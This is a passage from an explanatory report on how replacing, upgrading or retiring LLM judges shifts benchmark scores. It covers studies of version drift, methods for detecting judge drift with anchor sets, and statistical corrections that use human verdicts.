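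The actual change is usually smaller, because the old and new judges agree on many of the disputed answers. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 answers and the two remaining judges disagree on 120. If the old and new judges give different verdicts on 40 of those, 40 of the panel's verdicts change. If 25 become passes and 15 become fails, the score rises by 1 percentage point.

How far a replacement judge could move the pass rate depends on which judge leaves. On Microsoft's benchmark of questions about Office files, the panel currently passes about 54% of claims. The next table shows the lowest and highest pass rates that any replacement could produce. The lowest is the share of claims that both remaining judges pass, and the highest adds every claim on which they disagree.

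| Judge withdrawn | Remaining judges disagree on | Possible pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% | 41% to 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 42% to 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 53% to 64% |

Losing GPT-5.4 would matter most, because it is the middle judge in strictness and its verdict nearly always matches the panel's. Gemini is the strictest judge and is usually outvoted when the panel splits, so an even stricter replacement would hardly change the results, but a lenient one could raise the pass rate by up to 10 points.

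It is hard to know in advance which company's model will be in the middle on strictness. On the Wisedocs benchmark it was generally Gemini, while GPT-5.5 was the strictest judge and Claude tended to overlook small errors. The best guide is therefore the panel's verdicts on the benchmark it is grading. If the benchmark's makers have stored each judge's verdicts separately, they can calculate all three limits before any company announces a retirement.

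The limit must also be calculated separately for each tested model, because an overall limit of 12% does not guarantee that the ranking will hold. If the remaining judges disagree on 6% of one model's answers and 20% of another's, the first score can move by at most 6 points and the second by at most 20. If the scores move in opposite directions, the gap between them can change by up to 26 points.

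A panel that averages its judges' scores has no comparable protection. If one of three judges is replaced by a judge whose pass rate is 24 percentage points lower, the average falls by 8 points. On FACTS Grounding, which now averages two judges, the same change would lower the score by 12 points.

### Should all the judges change at once?

Replacing judges one at a time could change a benchmark's results substantially, even if no single replacement looks serious. If the two remaining judges disagree on 12% of answers each time, replacing all three original judges could change as many as 36% of verdicts.

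Replacing two or three judges at once removes the limit, because the new judges form a majority and can overturn even the old panel's unanimous verdicts. The advantage is a single, visible break in the scores. Google published a second version with new scores, so readers at least know that the two leaderboards differ. Replacing all three judges at once is probably cleaner than replacing them one at a time if the benchmark's makers can regrade all the old answers, but one at a time is safer if they don't have those answers.

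The replacement a company recommends for a withdrawn model may not be the closest match as a judge. Companies presumably choose it to suit ordinary customers, who care about quality and price, while a benchmark needs a judge that gives similar verdicts. Google Cloud recommended Gemini 2.0 Flash in place of Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the test of FACTS judges, with the old prompt for both, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 96% of responses and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 85%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the better judge, with a macro-F1 of 63.4, but if a benchmark had followed Google's advice, the scores from its Gemini judge would have fallen by about 11 points. The benchmark would also have needed another judge within nine months, when Google withdrew Gemini 2.0 Flash.

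### Judges that nobody can withdraw

A company can't take back a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so a benchmark's maintainers can keep using it as a judge for as long as they like, and other researchers can run the same judge. They all need suitable hardware, and changing the hardware or software may still alter a few verdicts.

A judge that remains available can still become outdated as the tested models improve. Omni-Judge, the small grader released with Omni-MATH, is still available, but it makes too many mistakes when grading recent models' answers to rank those models reliably.

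In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of ageing in models they had trained as judges. They collected answers from nine models to two sets of questions, DeepScaleR (Olympiad-style mathematics) and MMLU-Pro. Four older or smaller models solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and five newer or larger ones solved 42% to 50%. For each question, the judge saw one right and one wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the right one.

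The team trained three judges on the weaker models' answers, using three training methods for each. In all nine cases, the judge was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger models' mathematics answers than on the weaker models'. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

A judge's training data mattered more than how hard the answers were. In eight of the nine cases, judges trained on the stronger models' answers were more accurate on those than on the weaker models' answers. Strong models' mistakes might still be harder for any judge to spot, but that doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

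Another remedy, which takes fewer resources, is to continue training the old judge on newer answers. The researchers tried this on mathematics with one training method, DPO, which trains a judge to favor correct verdicts over incorrect ones. The table shows each judge's accuracy on the stronger models' answers minus its accuracy on the weaker models' answers, in points.

| Judge | Trained on weaker models' answers | After further training on stronger models' answers |
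|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5 | −2.9 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Mistral 24B | −3.2 | −0.8 |

Judges were also usually less accurate on questions that were not in their training data than on questions that were, by up to 10.2 points, even though all the answers they graded were new to them. Developers who train their own judge for a benchmark and later add questions should therefore expect it to be less accurate on the new ones.

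These results come from small judges that compared answers without a reference answer. A large general-purpose model with a good reference answer may age more slowly. The results also reflect the strength of the tested models more than their age, since one of the "older" models came out a month after two of the "newer" ones.

Retraining keeps a judge up to date, but it also creates a new judge. Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on newer answers can replace older ones with little loss, because their accuracy on the weaker models' mathematics answers differed by only −3.3 to +2.1 points. But judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. Two judges that are each right on 80% of comparisons can disagree on as many as 40% of them if their mistakes don't overlap.

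## How do scores drift when a newer judge takes over?

A newer version of a judge can score the same answers higher or lower, or rank them in a different order, and knowing only that it is newer is not enough to predict which. The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the answers fixed and change only the judge's version. In one, the share of papers the judge would accept fell from 62% to 10%.

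### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge as a formula that turns an answer x into a score:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of x on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, and b is an offset that applies to every answer. The score map g turns the result into a number on the grading scale. A new version of the judge can change the weights, the offset or the score map.

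Suppose the old judge gives soundness a weight of 0.6 and novelty a weight of 0.4. The last three columns show how a new version might score the same three proposals:

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | Offset raised by 1 | Weights swapped | Score map nearly flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

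If only the offset changes, every score shifts by the same amount, so the order stays the same and subtracting 1 recovers the old scores. If the weights change, the order can change, as it does here, where B now scores above A. No table can convert the old scores to the new ones, because A and C had the same old score and now have different ones. If the score map becomes nearly flat, the proposals all get nearly the same score, even if the judge still detects their strengths and faults.

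With a pass mark of 6, the old judge passes A and C, while the judge with swapped weights passes B and C. The pass rate is two out of three with either judge, so a benchmark score can stay the same even when individual verdicts change.

### Three upgrades, one set of proposals

Zhang and Yang tested this on 348 research proposals derived from submissions to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026. The conferences' reviewers had already scored each proposal for soundness. The judges were two versions each of Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral Small, all with downloaded weights, so no company could change them during the test. Both versions in each pair graded the same proposals with the same prompt.

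The anchor set, which every judge graded several times, had 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 proposals formed a wider pool, but most of the pool results use only 220 of them. The researchers later added GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API.

The table gives the shift in average score in standard deviations. For the Qwen and GPT judges, one standard deviation is about 1.5 points. The last column shows the gap between the sound and flawed anchors under the old and new versions, and a larger gap is better.

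| Upgrade | Shift on the anchor set | Shift on the pool | Gap between sound and flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter | 3.52 to 3.11 |

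Qwen is the simplest case. The new version was about half a point more lenient on both sets, and more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals alike. Most of the change was a uniform shift in scores.

Gemma's average shift on the pool was small because much larger shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower, the middle third 0.20 higher and the strongest third 0.43 higher. This pattern alone doesn't show that the order of the proposals changed, as Zhang and Yang take it to, because a judge that used more of the scale would also lower weak proposals and raise strong ones while keeping them in the same order. Gemma 3 gave every anchor between 6 and 8, so Gemma 4 likely did use somewhat more of the scale. The two versions' rankings agreed with each other less than repeated rankings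 by either version did, which is stronger evidence that the order changed.

Gemma 4's ranking also seems to be better. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five downloaded judges. Scores can therefore drift because the judge has improved, but even then new scores are hard to compare with old ones.

Gemma's scores shifted more on the anchor set than on the pool, while GPT's shifted less. With an acceptance threshold of 6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 12.5% of the anchors and 32.7% of the pool. A small set of chosen examples can therefore give a poor estimate of how far scores will move on a whole benchmark.

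### How much would the ranking have changed anyway?

A judge with some randomness in its settings will not produce exactly the same ranking twice, so Zhang and Yang had the same version grade the pool a second time and compared the change in ranking with the change from switching versions. The table shows the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed, with the Kendall correlation between the two rankings in brackets. If two rankings were unrelated, about 70% of that top group would change. For GPT, only the new version graded the pool twice.

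| Judge | Old version against new | Old version twice | New version twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 37% (0.61) | 24% (0.70) | 29% (0.68) |
| Gemma | 39% (0.51) | 24% (0.70) | 11% (0.82) |
| Mistral | 59% (0.18) | 38% (0.34) | 3% (0.76) |
| GPT | 27% (0.66) | – | 18% (0.82) |

Most of the change for Qwen came from ordinary randomness. Switching to the newer version changed the selection by only about 10 points more than rerunning the same version did. Gemma's order changed much more than randomness can explain.

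The exact size of the excess is uncertain. Zhang and Yang report 12 points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral, but those figures imply that 38%, 52% and 34% of the selection changed between versions, respectively, which doesn't follow from the table. The paper therefore seems to contain two different calculations. Ties may partly explain the discrepancy, at least for Mistral. When most proposals have the same score, the top 30% depends mainly on how the program breaks ties. Tie-breaking also explains why Mistral Small 3.2 appeared so consistent when it graded twice.

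### The judge that gave nearly everything the same score

Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals in the pool. It was more lenient on average than its predecessor, but the average is not very informative when a judge has almost stopped distinguishing between proposals.

A software fault does not explain this. The program could read all 252 replies that Zhang and Yang checked, and the judge's written reasons were specific to each proposal. The new version still noticed faults, but its scores no longer reflected them. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found slightly more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones (8.75 on average compared with 8.0), whereas Mistral Small 3.1 had found slightly fewer in the flawed ones.

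Changing the temperature made no real difference. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning helped somewhat, reducing the share of anchors with the most common score from 90% to 65%. The same judge worked fairly well on a different task, reviewing 48 short pieces of Python code. No score accounted for more than 31% of its grades, and it told correct code from faulty code almost as well as its predecessor, although it was much more lenient.

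On a pass/fail benchmark, a judge that collapsed like this would pass or fail nearly every answer, depending on which side of the pass mark its most common score fell.

### Would the same facts bring the two versions together?

A newer version of a judge might grade differently because it has more information about the subject. If so, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer together.

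Zhang and Yang had another model, phi-4, write a few neutral facts about each proposal, such as which algorithm it would modify and which datasets it would use. As a placebo, they also tried general facts about the research field, with no information about the proposal. The test used 80 proposals for Qwen and 48 for Gemma. The table shows the absolute gap between the old and new versions' average scores, in standard deviations.

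| What both versions received | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the grading instructions | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| The same, plus facts about the proposal | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| The same, plus general facts about the field | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The facts about the proposal narrowed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations on average, which could easily be chance. The irrelevant facts narrowed it more. The small effect therefore seems to come from having extra text in the prompt, whatever the text contains.

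The facts unsurprisingly had little effect, because they mostly restated the proposal, which both versions had already read, and matched only about 5% of the flaws the reviewers had identified. The test rules out a lack of basic information as the cause of the gap, but not a difference in expertise.

The researchers also gave both versions short lists of defects from the human reviews. These lists covered about 29% of the flaws. They narrowed the gap on flawed proposals by 0.18 standard deviations, but this was not statistically significant, and a follow-up with the Mistral judges found no benefit. Attaching another proposal's defects to a sound one lowered its score by 0.95 points with Qwen 3.5 and 0.30 with Qwen 3.6. The two versions therefore differ partly in how much official-sounding criticism lowers the scores they give.

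A newer judge may also have been trained on some of the papers. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the proposals and Qwen 3.5 recognised 12%. But Qwen's shift was nearly as large on proposals from 2026, after the training data ended, so this can't be the main cause.

Zhang and Yang also used a model to compare the two versions' written reasons whenever their scores differed by at least a point. In 46% of these cases for Qwen, both versions made essentially the same assessment but gave different scores. For Gemma and Mistral, the shares were only 19% and 16%, and the two versions usually cited different defects. No human checked these classifications, so they are only a rough guide.

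### Does an upgrade make a judge more accurate?

Yang and colleagues, who also studied juries made from repeated calls to one model, tested two kinds of upgrade. They used increasingly large versions of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. The judges had to pick the better of two responses on three datasets, and the researchers checked whether each step up improved accuracy. With three steps in each family and three datasets, this made 18 tests. About one would look significant by luck, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

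The only reliable gain came from moving from the 1.7 to the 4 billion parameter Qwen3 judge, and only on two of the three datasets. On LLMBar, the set designed to mislead judges, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 judge was right 76.9% of the time, slightly less often than the smallest, at 77.9%. No MiniMax step changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points, and none of the nine comparisons was significant even before the correction.

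These results measure accuracy but provide little evidence about strictness, which largely cancels out when a judge compares two answers. Successive MiniMax releases may still give different verdicts, because a new version can correct some mistakes and make as many new ones.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared human and language-model ratings of how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. With a simple prompt, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement with people from 56% to 36% on one set of queries and from 60% to 39% on another. About 28% of all ratings went from right to wrong. The paper describes this figure as a share of the older model's correct ratings, but 28% of those would be too few to lower agreement by 20 points.

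The same upgrade slightly raised agreement on both sets when the prompt split the task into several questions, although 11.5% of ratings still went from right to wrong. A prompt that suits the old judge may therefore not suit the new one.

Smaller upgrades were less disruptive. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned only 2.3% of ratings from right to wrong. Google also forced a switch from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. With the simple prompt, the replacement agreed with people more often, with agreement rising from 43% to 54% on one set and from 44% to 62% on the other. A benchmark redirected to the new model would probably have a better judge for this task, but at least 11% of its ratings would have changed.

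### Are newer judges stricter?

Many people who run benchmarks expect a newer judge to be stricter. The best evidence for this comes from *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), in which twenty models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept.

On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. On 60 of those papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. Neither newer model accepted a paper that the older one had rejected. Randomness can't explain such large changes, since repeating a review with the same version changed the decision on at most 5 of 24 papers. Telling the judges that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help, as Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted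 12%.

The acceptance rate did not fall steadily, however. On that smaller sample, successive versions of Opus accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12% of papers, while human reviewers voted to accept 31% of the time. Guo compared eleven pairs of consecutive model generations from three companies. The share of accepted papers fell by 25 to 71 percentage points in six pairs and changed by no more than 12 points in the other five.

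The newer Claude was stricter largely because it wrote more critical reviews. Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate the papers from the reviews alone. GPT-6.1 Sol accepted 35% to 38% of papers when given Opus 4.6's reviews, but only 1% when given Opus 5.5's. After another model reworded the reviews in neutral language, Opus 5.5's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's listed 12. Most of the extra criticisms seem fair, because GPT-6.1 Sol found support in the paper for 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older one's.

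This suggests that newer judges might be stricter because more capable models find more faults. But Qwen 3.6 mentioned more defects per proposal than Qwen 3.5 and still gave higher scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is more capable than V4 Flash, graded Zhang and Yang's anchors 0.42 standard deviations more leniently than V4 Flash did.

In essay grading, a newer judge can be either more lenient or stricter. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had old and new versions of several judges score the same 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points stricter from 4.5 to 4.6. If a school had switched from 4.5 to 4.6, its students would have appeared to get much worse at writing. Amazon hosted all the judges, so changes in how it ran the models could explain some of the shifts.

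*OneDayAgent* (2026), which describes a system for long AI agent tasks, reports a change of judge on an actual benchmark. The researchers graded a set of results with Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March. By July they could no longer use that model, so they regraded the same results with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the score fell from 80.4% to 77.3%. For example, the old judge had accepted a summary of some data, but the new one checked the Excel file and found that it did not meet the criterion. The 3-point gap is small compared with those in Guo's study, but it could easily decide which of two leading systems ranks first.

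The next table collects the upgrades for which these studies measured strictness. For peer review, it gives only the two comparisons on random papers.

| Task | Upgrade | Effect on grading |
|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by 0.33 standard deviations |
| Research proposals | Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear overall shift |
| Research proposals | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient by 0.45 standard deviations |
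| Research proposals | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Stricter by 0.73 standard deviations |
| Essays | Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | More lenient by 45 points in 1,000 |
| Essays | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Stricter by 133 points in 1,000 |
| Essays | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Stricter by 19 points in 1,000 |
| Essays | Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | More lenient by 125 points in 1,000 |
| Essays | Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | Stricter by 71 points in 1,000 |
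| Peer review | Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Stricter by 52 percentage points |
| Peer review | Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Stricter by 53 percentage points |
| Agent tasks | Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | Stricter by 3 percentage points |

Seven of the twelve upgrades made the judge stricter and four made it more lenient, so the assumption that newer judges are stricter does not hold in general. It held for six of the seven upgrades among the commercial models that most panels use, which come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That sample is small and unrepresentative, and the two peer-review comparisons probably exaggerate the usual effect because they compare versions on either side of a large drop in scores. On FACTS Grounding, GPT-5 was slightly more lenient than GPT-4o when both used the old prompt. It is reasonable to guess that the next judge from one of these companies will be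 stricter, but the evidence is too weak to justify adjusting any scores.

Staying within the same family seems to limit the disruption. When Zhang and Yang treated judges from different families as replacements for one another, 40% to 77% of the top-30% selection changed, compared with 34% to 52% for upgrades within a family.

### What does this imply for a panel?

All these experiments replaced a judge that worked alone, so we can only infer the effect on a panel's benchmark score. In most of them, the judge made open-ended judgments about proposals, papers or essays, with no reference answer. Scores should drift less when the judge only checks whether an answer contains a stated fact, because finding extra faults then matters less. The 3-point change in *OneDayAgent*, where the judge checked specific criteria, fits this expectation, but it is only one case.

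*Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies methods from refereeing wargames to AI judges, comes closest to directly testing the effect of a new judge. Replacing the only judge changed 7.9% of outcomes, while dropping one judge from a panel of four changed 3.8%. The researchers point out that dropping one of four judges is a smaller change than replacing the only one. They did not test replacing one member of a panel.

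A majority vote limits the effect of one judge's drift, but does little if all the judges drift in the same direction. Guo's smaller sample of 24 papers shows how large the effect could be. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 18 of the 22 papers for which it had a valid review, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 19 of 24 and GPT-6 Sol accepted 7 of 24. Claude and Gemini must have both accepted at least 13 of the same papers, so a majority vote of the three would have accepted those papers too.

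Replacing only Claude with Opus 5.5, which accepted 3 papers, would have cut the panel's total to at most 10, because every accepted paper would have needed a vote from Opus 5.5 or GPT. If Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.1 Sol had also replaced the other two judges, the three new judges would have cast only 6 votes to accept. Each paper needs two votes, so the new panel could have accepted at most 3 of the 24.

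## How can scores be kept comparable across a change of judge?

The surest way to keep scores comparable is to store every answer and have the new judge or panel grade the old answers again. Formulas can also convert old scores into new ones, but most only correct for a difference in general strictness. Both methods require someone to notice that the judge has changed, which is easy to miss when a company redirects a model's name to a different model.

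### Did the models get worse, or did the judge get stricter?

If newly tested models score lower than expected, the models may be worse or the judge may have become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a way to tell which has happened. Li designed it for companies that use a judge to monitor a product, but a benchmark that keeps grading new answers could use it too.

1. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of answers, the anchor set. The judge scores them as well, and the average difference between the two is the baseline.
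2. After every fifth new answer, the program sends the judge one randomly chosen anchor.
3. One alarm goes off if the judge's scores on the anchors move away from the baseline. The anchors never change, so only a change in the judge can cause this, apart from chance.
4. Another alarm goes off if the judge's scores for new answers fall well below normal. A worse product or a stricter judge can cause this.
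5. If only the alarm for new answers goes off, the program blames the product. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of answers after the other one, it blames the judge.

The anchor alarm works like a series of bets. The program starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. Each anchor multiplies the stake by

e = 1 + λ(g₀ − g)

where g is (judge's score − human score + 1)/2, g₀ is the baseline value of g, and λ is the size of the bet. If the judge has become 0.1 stricter on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ is 1, a typical anchor multiplies the stake by 1.05, and the stake passes 100 after 95 anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. Li ran ten such series, one in each direction for five grading criteria, so the total chance of a false alarm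 was at most 10%.

An ordinary significance test lacks this protection. When Li repeated one after every anchor at the usual 5% level, it gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other, because each repetition added another chance of error.

The datasets were HelpSteer2 (chatbot replies) and TL;DR (summaries), each with 1,498 human-rated items. Every run had 1,200 answers, and any change to the judge started at answer 300. The original judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li either replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient, or gave it a stricter prompt. The table shows results with 200 anchors.

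| What happened | Program's verdict | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Judge changed (false alarm) | 2 of 60 runs | 2 of 60 |
| The product got worse | Product changed | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| New judge model | Judge changed | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, 50-answer window | Judge changed | 50 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, 300-answer window | Judge changed | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

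The stricter prompt better tests whether the program identifies the right cause. The alarm for new answers reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could not have set it off.

The method needs many anchors. With 50 anchors, and one sent after every 20 answers, it detected the new judge model in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li artificially made the judge much stricter, the same setup wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. The method is also slow. With 200 anchors, it typically took about 500 answers to detect the new judge, so a benchmark with 300 questions might finish grading a model before the method detected the change.

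A benchmark that grades each new model in one batch can use a simpler method and regrade the whole anchor set before each batch, then compare the verdicts with the stored ones. This doesn't require human labels, because the old judge's verdicts can serve as the baseline. The comparison can show that the verdicts have changed, but not whether the new ones are better. Repeated testing is still a problem, because twenty such checks at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

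### Testing a replacement before using it

When the maintainers know that a change is coming, they can test the new judge first. Zhang and Yang propose doing this with about 200 calls on an anchor set that includes answers known to be sound and answers known to be flawed. Their test asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge stopped telling answers apart? | It gives more than half of the anchors the same score, or the standardised gap between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30 | Do not use it |
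| Has the order changed? | The old and new rankings agree less than repeated rankings by either version do | Regrade everything, or keep the old judge |
| Have scores only shifted? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of pass/fail decisions | Convert old scores with a formula fitted to the anchors |

The order of the questions matters because averages alone can't distinguish these problems. For example, a formula could have corrected Mistral Small 3.2's more lenient average while leaving in place a judge that gave nearly every proposal the same score.

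The second question is too sensitive as written. On the anchors, the rankings by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, while repeated rankings by the same version had correlations of 0.89 and 0.92. That small difference would require full regrading. All four upgrades for which Zhang and Yang report repeated rankings would fail this question, so none would reach the third. They still recommend calibration for the GPT upgrade, because the rule they fixed in advance for that test used only the 10% limit and the gap between sound and flawed anchors. To be usable, the test would need to allow for small changes in order.

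Zhang and Yang also chose the thresholds after seeing most of their data, so the exact values are only a starting point. Sets of 16 to 24 well-chosen anchors gave the same diagnosis as all 48 at least 94% of the time for Qwen and Gemma. When eight anchors were chosen at random, 62% of the sets did not allow a comparison between sound and flawed proposals.

Results close to a threshold need to be checked on a larger set. The 12.5% disagreement between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the anchors was just above the limit, and smaller sets of anchors led to the same diagnosis only about 70% of the time. The much larger disagreement on the wider pool confirmed the diagnosis.

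### What calibration can repair

Calibration means fitting a formula that predicts the new judge's score from the old judge's score. For the GPT upgrade, Zhang and Yang used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting conversion that never reverses the order of two scores. Fitting it to the anchors cut disagreement about which proposals passed from 32.7% to 19.1%. They made this comparison after seeing their main results, so it is less convincing than a planned test.

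The same conversion did not help a benchmark user who wants the top 30% of proposals. The old and new judges' selections shared 73% of their proposals both before and after the conversion, because it preserves the order of the scores and so cannot change which proposals rank highest.

Calibration was much less useful for the other upgrades. The table shows each formula's average error, in points, in predicting the new judge's score for each proposal after the formula was fitted to 40 anchors.

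| Conversion | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| Add a constant | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| Straight line | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.85 | 1.37 |

Even for Qwen, where most of the change was a uniform shift, the best formula reduced the error by only 0.02 points. It can correct the average much better than it can predict individual scores. For Gemma, every formula made the predictions worse. Part of the reason is that Gemma 3 gave all the anchors between 6 and 8, so the anchors provided no information about lower scores. A straight line fitted to 24 of them was

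new score = 2.5 × old score − 11.67

which converts an 8 to 8.3 but a 4 to −1.7. Better anchors would not have solved the whole problem. A straight line fitted to the entire pool still removed less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed, for both Qwen and Gemma.

A conversion formula receives only the old score, so it cannot separate two answers that the old judge scored equally. The same problem affects the scores of whole models. On the Olympiad mathematics benchmark, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 almost equally, while GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, scored them more than five points apart. To reproduce that gap, a formula would also need the identity of the model that wrote the answers as an input, and it would then have no advantage over regrading them.

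### Correcting scores with human verdicts

Benchmark makers can convert both judges' scores to estimates of what people would have decided, instead of converting one judge's scores to the other's. For each judge, they use a sample of answers graded by people to estimate a, the share of good answers that the judge passes, and b, the share of bad answers that it fails. The error-rate formula given earlier, t = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1), then converts the judge's observed pass rate p into an estimate t of the true pass rate.

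For the careful judge in the earlier example (a = 0.95, b = 0.90), an observed score of 69.5% is corrected to 0.595/0.85, or 70%. If the lenient judge (a = 0.98, b = 0.40) replaced it, the raw score would rise by 17 points, but the corrected score would still be 70%. As Fiedler points out, correcting the new judge's scores doesn't require new human verdicts, because the new judge can grade the answers people have already labelled. A majority vote can also be corrected by treating the whole panel as one judge with its own a and b.

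The correction adds uncertainty, because a and b are estimates. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the variance of t is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the human sample. The last two terms in the numerator come from the human sample, so grading more answers with the judge doesn't reduce them. A poor judge makes the denominator small, which magnifies all three terms.

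Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that starts from the human verdicts and uses the judge to adjust them:

t = h + λ(p − p_L)

Here h is the share of the labelled answers that people pass, p_L is the share of those answers that the judge passes, and λ is the weight given to the judge. For example, if people pass 72% of the labelled answers, and the judge passes 71.5% of the same answers but 69.5% of the unlabelled ones, the unlabelled answers are probably slightly worse. With λ = 0.7, the estimate is 72 − 0.7 × (71.5 − 69.5), or 70.6%. The program chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate, so it gives little weight to a poor judge.

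*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method is more precise than the error-rate formula in large samples. The next table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the two judges above. They are calculated from the published variance formulas, assuming a true pass rate of 70%, 1,000 answers graded only by the judge, and 200 graded by both the judge and people.

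| Method | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | ± 6.4 | ± 6.4 |
| Error-rate formula | ± 5.2 | ± 12.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 4.0 | ± 5.6 |

With the lenient judge, the error-rate formula gives a far less precise score than the 200 human verdicts alone. Even with the careful judge, the corrected score is too uncertain to separate models a few points apart. The raw score's margin is only ± 2.9 points, but it leaves out the judge's systematic errors.

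With the error-rate formula, the labelled answers don't have to come from the model being scored. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the formula remains accurate when the share of good answers differs between the labelled sample and the scored model's answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased when the shares differ, so it generally needs human verdicts for each tested model.

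The error rates often differ between models. In Fiedler's biology data, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the formula with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind. Estimating the error rates separately for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate. Prediction-powered inference did best, but it put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, about three times the true gap.

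People who use the correction can't always check this assumption. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. The judge was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. But the labelled sample contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the same error rates applied to such pairs. They call this assumption plausible but untested.

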